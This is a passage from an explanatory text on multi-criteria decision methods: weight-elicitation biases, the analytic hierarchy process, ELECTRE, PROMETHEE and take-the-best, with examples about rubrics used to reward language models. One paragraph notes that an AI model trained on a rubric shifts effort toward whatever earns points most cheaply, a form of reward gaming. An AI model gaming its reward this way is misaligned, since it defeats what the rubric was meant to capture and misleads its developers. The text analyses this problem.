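- 0.12 when people stated importance directly;
- 0.62 with swing weighting, the procedure that the Nirex group used;
- 0.63 to 0.78 when people adjusted one of two imaginary options until they liked both equally.

Fischer's explanation was that people respond more to the range when a question makes them compare gains on one criterion with gains on another. Swing weighting requires this comparison and removes more than half of the error, but not all of it.

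The experiments do not all agree. Monat's review includes one by Goldstein in which students adjusted their weights as the range of apartment rents varied. Beattie and Baron found no sensitivity to range in five of their six experiments. In the sixth, participants judged leadership and interpersonal skills on invented scales that they could not relate to anything they knew, and the range affected their weights considerably. This exception fits Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's suggestion that people who judge the importance of rent may already have a plausible range of rents in mind from experience, and have little reason to revise that range when a landlord withdraws one flat.

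If so, analysts could keep the weights as they are and set the ends of each scale from experience. Monat tried this with 42 graduate students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute. Each named an excellent and a terrible value for a car's price and fuel economy, then weighted the criteria by importance. All of them ranked a Honda Accord first and a Saturn above a Chevrolet Cavalier. With swing weights and scales fitted to the three cars, 41 still ranked the Accord first, but six ranked the Cavalier above the Saturn. Monat counts these six answers as errors, but the Cavalier was $100 cheaper and only slightly worse on fuel economy and style, so a thrifty buyer could have preferred it.

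Range insensitivity doesn't always change the decision. In the 1978 experiment, the students' own revised weights led to a different best option than the correct weights in only three of 40 cases. The risk is greatest when a heavily weighted criterion hardly varies among the alternatives. Monat constructs a case in which price has a weight of 0.7 but the three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The $200 gap is stretched over the full scale, so the cheapest car wins even though the most expensive is much better on everything else. The cheapest car still wins if the buyer corrects the weights as far as Fischer's participants did with swing weighting.

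### Dividing a criterion, and levelling the weights

Stated weights also depend on how finely the list divides each objective. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had people weight lists that covered the same three objectives with three to six criteria. An objective received more total weight when the list split it into several criteria, an effect known as the splitting bias.

Splitting a criterion into parts can increase its total weight. Suppose a car buyer gives 100 points to price, 80 to safety and 60 to comfort, so that safety has a third of the total. If the list divides safety into crash protection and crash avoidance, the two parts should share the 80 points. But a buyer who sees two fairly important criteria may well give them 80 and 70, which raises safety's share to 150 points out of 310, or 48 percent.

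Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, objected that the early evidence was averaged over large groups and so didn't show that any individual behaved this way. In a later experiment with Vrolijk and Hämäläinen, she found that individuals' weights did change with the structure of the list. She traces several biases to the same two causes. People choose numbers that show the order of the criteria but little about the distances between them, and the analyst then rescales the numbers to add up to one. Every extra entry on the list therefore lowers the weights of the others. In another of her experiments, people who understood the method better showed less bias.

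The same habit pulls weights towards equality, a tendency known as the equalising bias. Someone who keeps to round numbers between 50 and 100 cannot make one criterion more than twice as heavy as another. The Nirex model needed far larger ratios, such as a weight for the repository's operating cost about 230 times the weight for accidental deaths among the public. If the group had spread its points evenly over the thirty criteria, the four cost criteria would have had 13 percent of the total weight instead of 71 percent.

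### Different questions, different weights

If people had definite weights in mind, every sound way of asking should recover them. Schoemaker and Waid (1982) tested this by having people weight the same four criteria in several ways, including stating weights directly, comparing the criteria in pairs, making trade-offs, and giving overall judgments, from which weights were inferred by regression. According to *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997), the directly stated weights were closest together and those from pairwise comparison were the most spread out. The rankings of the alternatives were still similar.

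Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen then ran a larger test over the internet with 407 people, most of them students. Each participant named three jobs that were realistic options for them, chose two to five criteria, and weighted those criteria by five methods in random order. Even with just three jobs to rank, all five methods put the same job first for only 69 percent of participants and gave the same complete ranking for 56 percent.

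At the end, the participants saw the overall scores without being told which method had produced them, and rated how well each set matched their own opinion. On a scale from 1 (best match) to 5 (worst), each method's average fell between 2.4 and 2.8, so people's satisfaction with the result is little help in deciding which weights to believe. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen attribute the differences in weights largely to the numbers that each method encourages people to use. With SMART, for instance, the reference score of 10 makes it natural to answer in multiples of 10.

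Weights can differ even more between methods when one of them asks about money. Von Winterfeldt, Eppel and Borcherding had 200 people weight criteria for American nuclear waste sites by four methods, including pricing out, in which people say how much money an improvement is worth. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen report that the weights from pricing out did not correlate with those from any of the other three. This casts doubt on deriving a price per life from a set of weights, as Phillips did.

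### The analytic hierarchy process

The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process in the 1970s, and it became one of the most widely used ways of setting weights. People compare the criteria two at a time, saying which is more important and by how much. They answer on a scale from 1 to 9, where 1 means equally important, 3 slightly more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely.

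Suppose the tenant adds a third criterion, quiet. She says rent is 3 times as important as the journey and 5 times as important as quiet, and the journey is twice as important as quiet. Each row of the table gives one criterion's importance relative to each column's criterion.

| | Rent | Journey | Quiet | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.648 |
| Journey | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.230 |
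| Quiet | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.122 |

Her answers don't quite fit together, since 3 times 2 is 6 and she said 5. If they did fit, every entry would be the ratio of two weights, and multiplying the matrix A by the column of weights w would give exactly 3w. Saaty's compromise for answers that conflict is the principal eigenvector, which is the solution of

Aw = λw

with the largest possible λ. One can find it by starting with equal weights, multiplying the matrix by them, rescaling the result to add up to one, and repeating until the weights stop changing.

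λ equals the number of criteria, n, when the answers are consistent, and grows as they conflict more. The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1). The consistency ratio is this index divided by the average index of randomly filled matrices of the same size, which is about 0.58 for three criteria. The tenant's λ is 3.004 and her ratio is 0.003. Saaty recommended that people reconsider their answers when the ratio exceeds 0.1.

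A low consistency ratio means only that the answers agree with one another. The tenant could pass the test without considering whether "rent" meant a difference of £400 or £200. She could also fail it because of the scale. If she calls rent strongly more important than the journey, and the journey strongly more important than quiet, the implied ratio of rent to quiet is 5 × 5, or 25. The scale stops at 9, and even that answer gives a consistency ratio just above the limit of 0.1.

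The scale is uneven at the lower end too. With two criteria, an answer of 1 gives each a weight of 0.50 and an answer of 2 gives the more important one 0.67, with no weight available in between. Salo and Hämäläinen proposed replacing the whole numbers with values such as 1.22, 1.5 and 1.86, which space the weights evenly. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen report that, in an earlier experiment, this scale made the results more accurate and the answers more consistent.

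In the full process, people also compare the alternatives in pairs on each criterion, and the original version rescales the alternatives' scores on each criterion to add up to one. Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a Short-coming of Saaty's Method of Analytic Hierarchies*, showed a problem this can cause. Their example starts with three equally weighted criteria and three alternatives, then adds a fourth alternative, D, that is an exact copy of B.

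| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| D | 9 | 1 | 9 | | 0.29 |

B ranks above A until D, the copy of B, is added, which puts A ahead. This is another form of the tenant's mistake, because the weights stay the same when the units change. On criterion 1, where B is strong, the ratings add up to 11 without D and 20 with it, so each rating point loses nearly half its value. On criterion 2, where A is strong, the sum rises only from 11 to 12. Belton and Gear proposed giving the best alternative on each criterion a score of 1, instead of making the scores add up to 1. B then stays ahead of A with or without the copy.

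Writing with Luis Vargas in 1984, Saaty defended such rank reversals. He argued that a copy carries information because people value some things less when they are common. He also advised leaving exact copies out of the comparison, and later offered a version of the method that rescales by the best alternative, for cases where rarity doesn't matter. Some buyers do want a coat that nobody else has, but the original calculation lowers B's score whether or not the buyer cares about rarity, and a buyer who does care could list it as a criterion. Excluding exact copies doesn't solve the problem. If D is slightly worse than B, with 8 instead of 9 on criteria 1 and 3, A still wins by 0.37 to 0.30.

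### When rough weights are good enough

All these errors would be less worrying if the exact weights seldom mattered, and there is good evidence that in some settings they don't. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the case in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). An improper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights nobody has fitted to data, for example one with equal weights. Dawes collected studies in which such models competed with expert judges and with weights fitted by regression to predict a known outcome. These are the correlations between prediction and outcome in three of them, with the regression weights tested on new cases:

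| Outcome | Expert or student judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades of graduate students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The random weights had the right signs but were otherwise arbitrary, and they still did better than the judges. Equal weights beat regression in the two studies of students because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance features of that sample. Wainer had reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind* (1976). *A multi-criterion experimental comparison of three multi-attribute weight measurement methods* (1998) compares elicited weights and reports that equal weights predicted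 better than those from SMART, which predicted better than those from the analytic hierarchy process.

These results depend on two conditions. Each criterion has to point the right way, so that a higher score makes a better outcome more likely whatever the other scores are. The criteria should also correlate positively, and a short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose n criteria have equal variance, every pair of them has correlation r, and the true weights add up to one. If S is the sum of the squared true weights, the correlation between the true weighted sum and the equally weighted one is the square root of

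(r + (1 − r)/n) / (r + (1 − r)S)

With four criteria and true weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, S is 0.30. The two sums correlate at 0.98 when r is 0.5, at 0.91 when r is 0, and at 0.53 when r is −0.3.

Applicants to a graduate school tend to resemble the first case, since those with good grades often have good test scores. Shortlists often resemble the last case. Once the alternatives that are worse on everything are gone, the rest tend to be better on one criterion but worse on another, such as cheap flats with long journeys. Which alternative ranks first then depends largely on the weights. Among the three leading Nirex sites, for example, the order on costs was the exact reverse of the order on robustness.

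Dawes's students had also earned their grades and test scores before anyone applied his formulas to them. Wrong weights can do more harm when someone produces the alternatives in order to score well. Suppose the same four criteria have equal weights, and a unit of effort adds one point on any of the first three but two points on the fourth, which is truly worth least. A producer who wants the highest total puts all the effort into the fourth criterion, where each unit adds 0.5 to the score but only 0.2 to the true value. The same effort on the first criterion would have added 0.4 to the true value, so half of the attainable value is lost, even if the equally weighted and true sums had correlated at 0.98 across ordinary alternatives.

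Contractors who know a tender's published weights are in this position, and so is an AI model being trained on a rubric, because each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. As the producer shifts effort to whatever earns points with the least effort, the correlations that made rough weights safe can also disappear. A good record on existing alternatives is therefore weak evidence that the same weights will work well as a target.

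## ELECTRE: pairwise comparison with vetoes

In 1965, the consultancy SEMA was helping firms choose new activities with MARSAN, a method that rated each candidate on 48 dimensions and added up the weighted ratings. Bouyssou and Vanderpooten (2011), in *Bernard Roy*, describe two faults in this method. Small advantages on several dimensions could make up for a major weakness on another, which SEMA's consultants thought undesirable. Many of the ratings were also verbal, and the more or less arbitrary numbers assigned to them had a large effect on the result.

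SEMA's engineers consulted Bernard Roy, who directed the company's scientific group. He devised ELECTRE, whose name abbreviates the French for "elimination and choice expressing reality", and set it out in full three years later in *Classement et choix en présence de points de vue multiples* (Roy, 1968). Roy compares alternatives two at a time instead of adding scores. Alternative *a* outranks *b* if there is a strong enough case that *a* is at least as good as *b*.

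### Two tests and a shortlist

The original method, now known as ELECTRE I, first tests how much support *a* has. The concordance index is the share of the total weight that belongs to criteria on which *a* scores at least as high as *b*:

c(a, b) = (sum of wᵢ over the criteria where gᵢ(a) ≥ gᵢ(b)) / (sum of all wᵢ)

If *a* and *b* are equal on a criterion, it counts for both. The analyst chooses a concordance threshold s, normally at least 0.5, and *a* passes if c(a, b) reaches it.

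The second test looks at the criteria that oppose *a*. Roy's 1968 version took the largest shortfall on any of them, as a fraction of the widest scale, and set one limit for it. Later versions give each criterion j its own veto threshold vⱼ. Then *a* outranks *b* if

c(a, b) ≥ s, and gⱼ(b) − gⱼ(a) < vⱼ on every criterion j where b is better.

Comparing a pair of alternatives has four possible results. If only one outranks the other, that one is preferred. If each outranks the other, the result is indifference, and if neither does, the result is incomparability.

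The last step is to select a shortlist called the kernel. No member of the kernel outranks another, and every alternative left out is outranked by at least one member. If the outrankings don't form a cycle, there is exactly one kernel. If they do, Roy treats the alternatives in the cycle as one.

Stricter thresholds make the shortlist longer because they produce fewer outrankings and so eliminate fewer alternatives. In Roy's own example with six objects, a concordance threshold of 0.70 and a discordance limit of 0.50 left a single object, and tightening either one added a second. An alternative that is incomparable with all the others is always in the kernel, however unusual it is, so the kernel isn't a list of the best alternatives.

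### The missing referral again

In the fever example, only answer A contains the referral, which carries 4 of the 12 points. B does at least as well as A on the four minor items, one of which both answers pass, so c(B, A) = 8/12 = 0.67. A does at least as well as B on the referral and the shared item, so c(A, B) = 6/12 = 0.50. If the concordance threshold is 0.65, only B outranks the other answer, and the kernel contains only B.

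If we add a veto that prevents an answer without a referral from outranking one with a referral, B no longer outranks A. A still has too few votes to outrank B, so the two are incomparable. Both stay on the shortlist, and a person has to choose between them.

Pairwise voting alone thus protects the referral no better than the weighted sum did. This is because tied items count for both answers, so with pass/fail items c(B, A) − c(A, B) always equals the difference between the two answers' shares of the points. Only the veto keeps the minor items from outvoting the referral.

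A veto can only block one answer from outranking another, but sometimes that is enough to settle a comparison. Suppose a third answer, C, passes every item except the one on the parent's worry. C outranks B with 10/12 of the votes. Without a veto, B also outranks C, because 8/12 clears the threshold, and the method treats the two as equally good. The veto stops B from outranking C, so C ranks above B.

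The same weakness appears in the example of the student choosing among fourteen used cars. Bouyssou and colleagues gave cost 10 votes, acceleration 8, and pick-up in traffic, brakes and road-holding 6 each. With a threshold of 0.65 and no vetoes, a Mitsubishi Colt outranks a Renault 19 because it wins 24 of the 36 votes by being cheaper and doing better on acceleration and pick-up. Yet the student had already ruled out the Colt for poor braking and road-holding. It scored 1.75 out of 4 for road-holding, against the Renault's 3.25. A veto threshold of one point on that criterion would have stopped the Colt from outranking the Renault.

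### Weights as votes

In ELECTRE I, the alternative that leads on a criterion gets that criterion's full weight, however small the lead, whereas in a weighted sum a narrow lead counts for little. The Renault 19 would have cost the student an estimated €16,966, €7 less than a Nissan Sunny, so it gets the full weight of ten for cost.

One clear advantage of votes over trade-off rates is that they don't depend on the range of the scores. When the landlord in the previous section withdrew one flat, the tenant had to change her weights to keep her preferences the same. With ELECTRE I, she could have kept the same weights, since flat A would still win on rent and flat B on the journey.

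The difference also means that weights chosen for one method can't be reused in the other. The student first chose weights for a weighted sum, giving 60 percent of the total to acceleration and pick-up. If those weights were used as votes, no car could outrank another that was better on both, even if the other car was worse on everything else. Bouyssou and colleagues then rescaled each criterion to run from its worst to its best value and converted the weights to match. Acceleration and pick-up now had 27 percent of the total and the two safety criteria had 45 percent, although the trade-offs hadn't changed.

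A choice of votes is harder to check than a trade-off rate. An analyst can check a trade-off rate by offering an exchange and asking whether the person would accept it. To check votes, the analyst would have to ask which groups of criteria should prevail over the rest, and a dozen criteria form thousands of groups.

Roy's school also built ELECTRE IV, which replaces weights with five definitions of outranking, each easier to satisfy than the one before. The method came out of a project in which the Paris transport authority had to help rank 12 metro extensions. The extensions affected several parties, and Roy and Słowiński explain that the ranking was not supposed to rest on the authority's own values.

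### Softer thresholds in ELECTRE III

ELECTRE III replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a gradual one. For each criterion the analyst sets an indifference threshold q, a larger preference threshold p and a still larger veto threshold v. Figueira, Mousseau and Roy (2005), in *ELECTRE Methods*, give the formulas. When the method tests whether *a* outranks *b*, and *b* is ahead on a criterion, the effect depends on the size of the lead:

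- up to q, the lead is negligible and *a* still gets the full vote;
- between q and p, the vote for *a* shrinks steadily from full to nothing;
- between p and v, *a* gets no vote, and a discordance index dⱼ rises steadily from 0 to 1;
- from v upwards, dⱼ is 1 and the criterion vetoes the outranking.

The result is a number between 0 and 1, the credibility of the statement that *a* outranks *b*. It starts from the concordance index and falls when discordance on some criterion is higher than concordance:

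ρ(a, b) = c(a, b) × product of (1 − dⱼ) / (1 − c(a, b)), over the criteria where dⱼ > c(a, b)

Suppose the judge grades the fever rubric's referral item from 0 to 10, with q = 1, p = 3 and v = 7, and the other verdicts stay the same. B's concordance over A is 0.67 whenever A leads by at least 3 grades on that item. If A leads by 5, discordance is (5 − 3)/(7 − 3) = 0.5, which has no effect because it is below the concordance. If A leads by 6, discordance rises to 0.75 and the credibility that B outranks A falls to 0.50. If A leads by 7, the credibility is zero. These thresholds matter only for graded scores, because the lead on a pass/fail item is either zero or the whole scale.

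ELECTRE III ranks the alternatives by building one order from the top down and another from the bottom up, then keeping the comparisons on which the two agree. Some pairs can remain incomparable.

Bouyssou and colleagues doubt that the credibility formula's exact values are as meaningful as they look. The formula gives a credibility of 0.40 both for a concordance of 0.40 with no opposition and for a concordance of 0.80 with a discordance of 0.90 on one criterion, which is close to a veto. Taking the smallest of c and the values 1 − dⱼ is just as sensible in general, but gives 0.40 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. The formula multiplies and divides its inputs as if they were measured quantities, whereas the early ELECTRE methods were designed to avoid such arithmetic.

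### Sorting into categories, and PROMETHEE's flows

Some decisions require judging each alternative against a standard instead of against its rivals. Roy and Słowiński describe a company that had to decide each week which invitations to tender to answer. It wanted to use nine criteria to sort the invitations into four categories, from unhesitating acceptance to unhesitating refusal. ELECTRE TRI, a method for tasks like this, grew partly out of work for a bank that was screening firms' requests for credit.

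The analyst defines each boundary between neighbouring categories with a profile, an imaginary alternative with a score on every criterion. The method compares each real alternative with the profiles, using the credibility index from ELECTRE III and a minimum credibility for outranking. The pessimistic rule assigns an alternative to the highest category whose lower boundary it outranks. The optimistic rule assigns it to the lowest category whose upper boundary is strictly preferred to it. The two rules disagree only when the alternative is incomparable with some boundary, so cases where they disagree deserve a closer look.

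Suppose the boundary of "acceptable" in the fever rubric is a pass on all five items, again with a cut-off of 0.65. B matches the boundary on 8 of the 12 points, so it is acceptable unless the referral carries a veto. A matches it on only 6, so it is unacceptable with or without the veto. Adding another answer to the comparison would not change either result.

PROMETHEE, which the Belgian researcher Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, goes further and gives each alternative a number. For every pair it computes π(a, b), the weighted degree to which the criteria favour *a* over *b*. A criterion on which *a* leads contributes some fraction of its weight, and that fraction can grow with the size of the lead. With n alternatives, the net flow of *a* is

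φ(a) = [sum of π(a, x) − sum of π(x, a)] / (n − 1), over all other alternatives x

In the fever example, B beats A on 6 of the 12 points and A beats B on 4. With only these two answers, B's net flow is 0.50 − 0.33 = +0.17 and A's is −0.17. The standard method has no veto to correct this result. One variant, PROMETHEE I, compares answers on each of the two sums separately and leaves a pair incomparable if the sums favor different answers, while PROMETHEE II ranks all answers by net flow.

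### Circles, and the influence of third alternatives

Majority voting can run in circles, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century, and voting among criteria has the same problem. Take three criteria of equal weight:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | good | poor | fair |
| y | fair | good | poor |
| z | poor | fair | good |

Each alternative beats the next on two criteria out of three. With a threshold of 0.65, x outranks y, y outranks z, and z outranks x. Raising the threshold to 0.70 removes all three outrankings and makes the alternatives incomparable. A veto on any gap between "good" and "poor" has the same effect.

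Roy expected circles to be rare, but Bouyssou and colleagues found one containing thirteen of the fourteen used cars when the concordance threshold was 0.60. ELECTRE I then treats all thirteen as equivalent, although one of them outranks almost every other car and another outranks almost none. At a threshold of 0.65, the circle disappears, leaving a shortlist of the Nissan Sunny, the Renault 19 and the 16-valve Peugeot 309.

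Strict preferences can't form a cycle when every item is pass/fail. Without vetoes, if one answer outranks another and the reverse doesn't hold, the first has the higher weighted sum, and a chain of falling sums can't return to its start. Vetoes don't change this, because an answer that fails a veto item can't outrank one that passes it. All the answers in a cycle would therefore have to pass the same veto items, and no veto would apply between them. As with Fishburn's theorem, cycles become possible once items can have a middle grade.

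A different way of counting wouldn't solve the general problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more candidates. If a rule always produces a complete ranking without circles, follows the voters when they are unanimous, and ranks any two candidates using only how the voters rank those two, then some voter is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. With criteria in place of voters, the dictator is a criterion that decides every comparison except those where the options tie on it, like the first criterion in a lexicographic rule. The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted sum, which also uses the sizes of the differences.

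ELECTRE I tests whether one alternative outranks another using only those two alternatives, and it does not produce a complete ranking. Once an analyst draws a shortlist or a ranking from the outrankings, however, other alternatives can affect how the two are placed. The ordinary Peugeot 309 outranks the Renault 19, but the Renault is on the shortlist of three because the 16-valve Peugeot outranks the ordinary one and does not outrank the Renault. If the 16-valve car is no longer for sale, the ordinary Peugeot returns to the shortlist and the Renault drops off. This resembles the rank reversals of the analytic hierarchy process, but here no scores or weights have changed their meaning.

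Small changes in the thresholds can matter as much. B's concordance over A in the fever example is 0.667, so a concordance threshold of 0.67 instead of 0.65 would have made the two answers incomparable even without a veto. Bouyssou and colleagues considered a veto threshold of 1.5 seconds on the student's acceleration test. It would stop a Mazda that took 30.4 seconds from outranking an Opel that took 28.9, but not from outranking the Nissan, which took 29.0. They ask why the threshold should not be 1.4 seconds, and have no principled answer.

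### How the outranking school replies

Roy and his colleagues see no need to repair incomplete or circular results, since in their view an outranking relation should contain only the preferences that an analyst can establish with confidence. If two alternatives are incomparable, the decision maker learns that the available information isn't enough to rank them, or that they are too different to compare easily. *An Overview of ELECTRE Methods and their Recent Extensions* lists the separate treatment of reasons for and against as a characteristic feature of these methods. Bouyssou and colleagues add that experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky and others have found circular preferences in people, so a method that rules out such preferences may misdescribe the person it is supposed to help.

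The fact that people have circular preferences is a weaker reason for acting on them. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x must still choose one, and the relation gives no reason to choose any of them. The reply is more convincing when the analysis only prepares for a decision. A committee that receives two incomparable bids can ask for more information or debate the disputed criterion. With a total score, it might not have noticed that there was anything to discuss.

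Figueira and colleagues concede that thresholds have no true values. They recommend varying the weights and thresholds across their plausible ranges and keeping only the conclusions that no plausible combination clearly contradicts. In the fever example with a veto on the referral, B fails to outrank A at any concordance threshold, so that conclusion is solid. Whether A outranks B is less certain, because a threshold of exactly 0.5 would allow it. The procedure protects against false precision, but it can leave few conclusions when the plausible ranges are wide.

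### One number for each alternative

Reinforcement learning requires a reward for every answer. Any two numbers are comparable, and numbers can't run in a circle, so an outranking relation has to lose something when a developer turns it into rewards. Bouyssou and colleagues derived two simple rankings of the cars at the 0.65 threshold, one from how many cars each car outranks and one from how many outrank it. They place three of the cars as follows, counting tied cars as one place:

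| | Outranks | Outranked by | Place by cars it outranks | Place by cars that outrank it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opel Astra | 7 | 3 | 3rd | 4th |
| Mitsubishi Colt | 5 | 6 | 5th | 7th |
| Renault 19 | 3 | 2 | 6th | 3rd |

The Opel and the Renault are incomparable, and the two rankings put them in opposite orders. The second ranking also places the Renault four places above the Colt, even though the Colt outranks it. A more careful procedure could avoid that contradiction, because when there are no circles, some set of numbers is always consistent with every outranking. In a circle like that of x, y and z, any set of numbers contradicts at least one outranking. Even without circles, the numbers would either put the Opel and the Renault in an arbitrary order or tie them, which would look the same as indifference.

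For the feverish baby, the veto leaves A and B incomparable. If both get the same reward, GRPO learns nothing from the pair, just as if they were equally good. If B gets more, training favours answers without a referral and the veto has no effect. Giving A more would protect the referral, but the votes and the veto don't establish that A is better, so the developer would have to add a rule that puts the referral first.

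PROMETHEE's net flow might seem a way round the problem, since it is already a number. If every item is pass/fail and a lead earns the item's full weight, however, the formula reduces to

φ(a) = n/(n − 1) × (a's share of the points − the group's average share)

GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, so the net flow gives the policy the same signal as the weighted sum, up to a constant factor.

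## Judging by one criterion at a time: the city-size experiments

ELECTRE and PROMETHEE use every criterion to compare two alternatives. Some simpler rules consider the criteria one at a time and stop at the first that distinguishes the alternatives. These rules need no trade-off rates and often no weights, so they avoid many of the errors people make in setting weights. In the 1990s the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested such a rule on which of two German cities has more inhabitants, a question with a known answer.

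### Cut-offs, priorities and eliminations

Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 that people often "satisfice" instead of searching for the best option. As Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) describe it in *Homo Heuristicus*, someone who meets options one after another sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it. A tenant might take the first flat she sees that costs no more than £900 a month and is no more than 40 minutes from work.

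If she applies the same two limits to a list of flats, she uses a conjunctive rule. Of the four flats in the earlier example, only A (£800, 34 minutes) passes. B (£1,000, 10 minutes) and D (£1,200, 18 minutes) cost too much, and C (£900, 50 minutes) takes too long to reach. A disjunctive rule accepts any alternative that is very good on at least one criterion. If "very good" means a rent of £800 or a journey of 10 minutes, A and B both pass. Robyn Dawes analysed these two rules in 1964, and in 1970 Hillel Einhorn published formulas that approximate them so that researchers could fit them to people's judgments.

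A lexicographic rule has no cut-offs. It selects A if rent is ranked first and B if the journey is, and it uses the other criterion only to break a tie.

Elimination by aspects, which Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, combines cut-offs with an order that varies by chance. An aspect is a feature that an alternative either has or lacks, such as a journey of under 20 minutes. The person picks an aspect at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, discards every alternative that lacks it, and repeats until one is left. If the tenant starts with the short journey, B and D remain, and a rent limit of £1,100 then leaves B. If she starts with a rent of at most £900, A and C remain, and a journey limit of 40 minutes then leaves A.

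An eliminated flat can't return, but minor aspects still affect the result because any of them may come first. In the fever rubric, the referral item has weight 4 and would eliminate answer B, which has no referral. The three items that only B passes have a combined weight of 6, and any of them would eliminate answer A. The temperature item eliminates neither, so B survives 60 percent of the time.

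### Which city is larger?

In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) used the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and nine yes/no facts about each, which they called cues. A cue's validity is how often it picks the larger city, among pairs of cities that differ on it. For example, when only one of two cities had a team in the top football league, that city was larger 87 percent of the time.

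| Cue | Validity | Share of pairs it separates |
|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Once held an exposition | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Team in the top football league | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| State capital | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| One-letter licence plate | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| University | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Formerly in East Germany | 0.51 | 0.27 |

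Their rule, take-the-best, is a lexicographic rule with an extra step for people who have not heard of every city:

1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess.
2. If you recognise both, recall the most valid cue for each.
3. If one city has the cue and you don't know that the other has it too, choose the first city and stop.
4. Otherwise go on to the next cue, and guess if none is left.

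Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared this rule with five methods that add up all the cues, counting recognition as a tenth cue. Tallying counts the cues a city is known to have, and weighted tallying adds up the validities of those cues. Two linear models also subtract points for cues a city is known to lack, one weighting all cues equally and the other weighting them by validity. The fifth method is multiple regression.

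These methods can disagree even about a simple pair of cities. In one illustration, city *a* has the best cue and city *b* has the second and third best. Take-the-best chooses *a*. Tallying, which here includes a point for recognition, chooses *b* by 3 to 2, and weighted tallying also chooses *b*, by 2.3 to 1.7. The equal-weight and validity-weighted models also subtract points for cues a city lacks. The equal-weight model produces a tie, and the validity-weighted model chooses *a* by 1.0 to 0.8.

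To compare the methods, Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who knew different numbers of cities and different shares of the facts about them. They made recognised cities larger than unrecognised ones in about 80 percent of comparisons, because they had found this figure among 26 students in Chicago. Each simulated person answered all 3,403 possible questions. These are the average shares of correct answers:

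| Method | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 65.8 |
| Weighted tallying | 65.8 |
| Multiple regression | 65.7 |
| Tallying | 65.6 |
| Cues in random order, stopping at the first that separates the cities | 64.7 |
| Linear model, validities as weights | 62.3 |
| Linear model, equal weights | 62.1 |

Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 of the 20 available facts for each pair, while the adding methods used all 20. Keeney and Raiffa had dismissed lexicographic rules as "naively simple" in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* without reporting a test, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein pointed out.

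The contest is weaker evidence about adding than the table suggests. The two linear models came last because of how they handled recognition. Most cities lack most of the cues, so a familiar city lost many points and often ended up below one that the simulated person had never heard of. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein gave these models the first step of take-the-best, the gap disappeared. With complete knowledge, all the main competitors did about equally well. Regression had also learned its weights from the test cities, and take-the-best had received the true order of the cues, so neither was tested on new cities.

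### Fitting old cases and predicting new ones

Jean Czerlinski joined Gigerenzer and Goldstein in 1999 for a larger test with 20 data sets, on subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries, school drop-out rates and rainfall. Each had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. The researchers used a random half of the objects to set the regression weights and the order of the cues, then tested the methods on the other half.

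Regression did best on the cases it had learned from, but on new cases take-the-best chose correctly in 71 percent of pairs, compared with 69 percent for equal weights and 68 percent for regression. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, attribute the reversal to overfitting. As in Dawes's studies of students, regression had fitted its weights partly to chance patterns in the sample, while take-the-best relies mostly on a few cues that remain valid in other samples. The order of the cues can also be overfitted. Of the 362,880 possible orders of the nine cues for German cities, the one that worked best on half the cities did worse on the other half than a simple ranking by validity.

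Take-the-best's average lead of two or three points depends on which methods it is compared with. Martignon and Laskey tried two Bayesian methods on the same 20 problems, and both predicted slightly better than take-the-best. The more elaborate one, which needed days of computing time, was ahead by up to three percentage points. Using all the cues therefore didn't make predictions worse when the method limited overfitting.

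How well take-the-best performs also depends on the data. Gigerenzer and colleagues show that no weighted sum can beat it if each of the best weights is larger than the sum of all later ones and take-the-best uses the cues in the same order. This held in four of the 20 data sets. Take-the-best also tends to beat equal weights when there are too few cues to tell all the objects apart, which for N objects means fewer than log₂N yes/no cues, or about 6.4 for 83 cities. When there are many cues, equal weights do better, because some cues make up for the mistakes of others. A 30-item rubric used to compare a handful of answers has many cues in this sense.

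Some evidence suggests that people notice which kind of problem they face. Rieskamp and Otto asked participants to act as bank consultants and judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. For one group, take-the-best gave the correct answer about 90 percent of the time, and for the other group a weighted sum did. With feedback, choices that matched take-the-best became more common in the first group and less common in the second.

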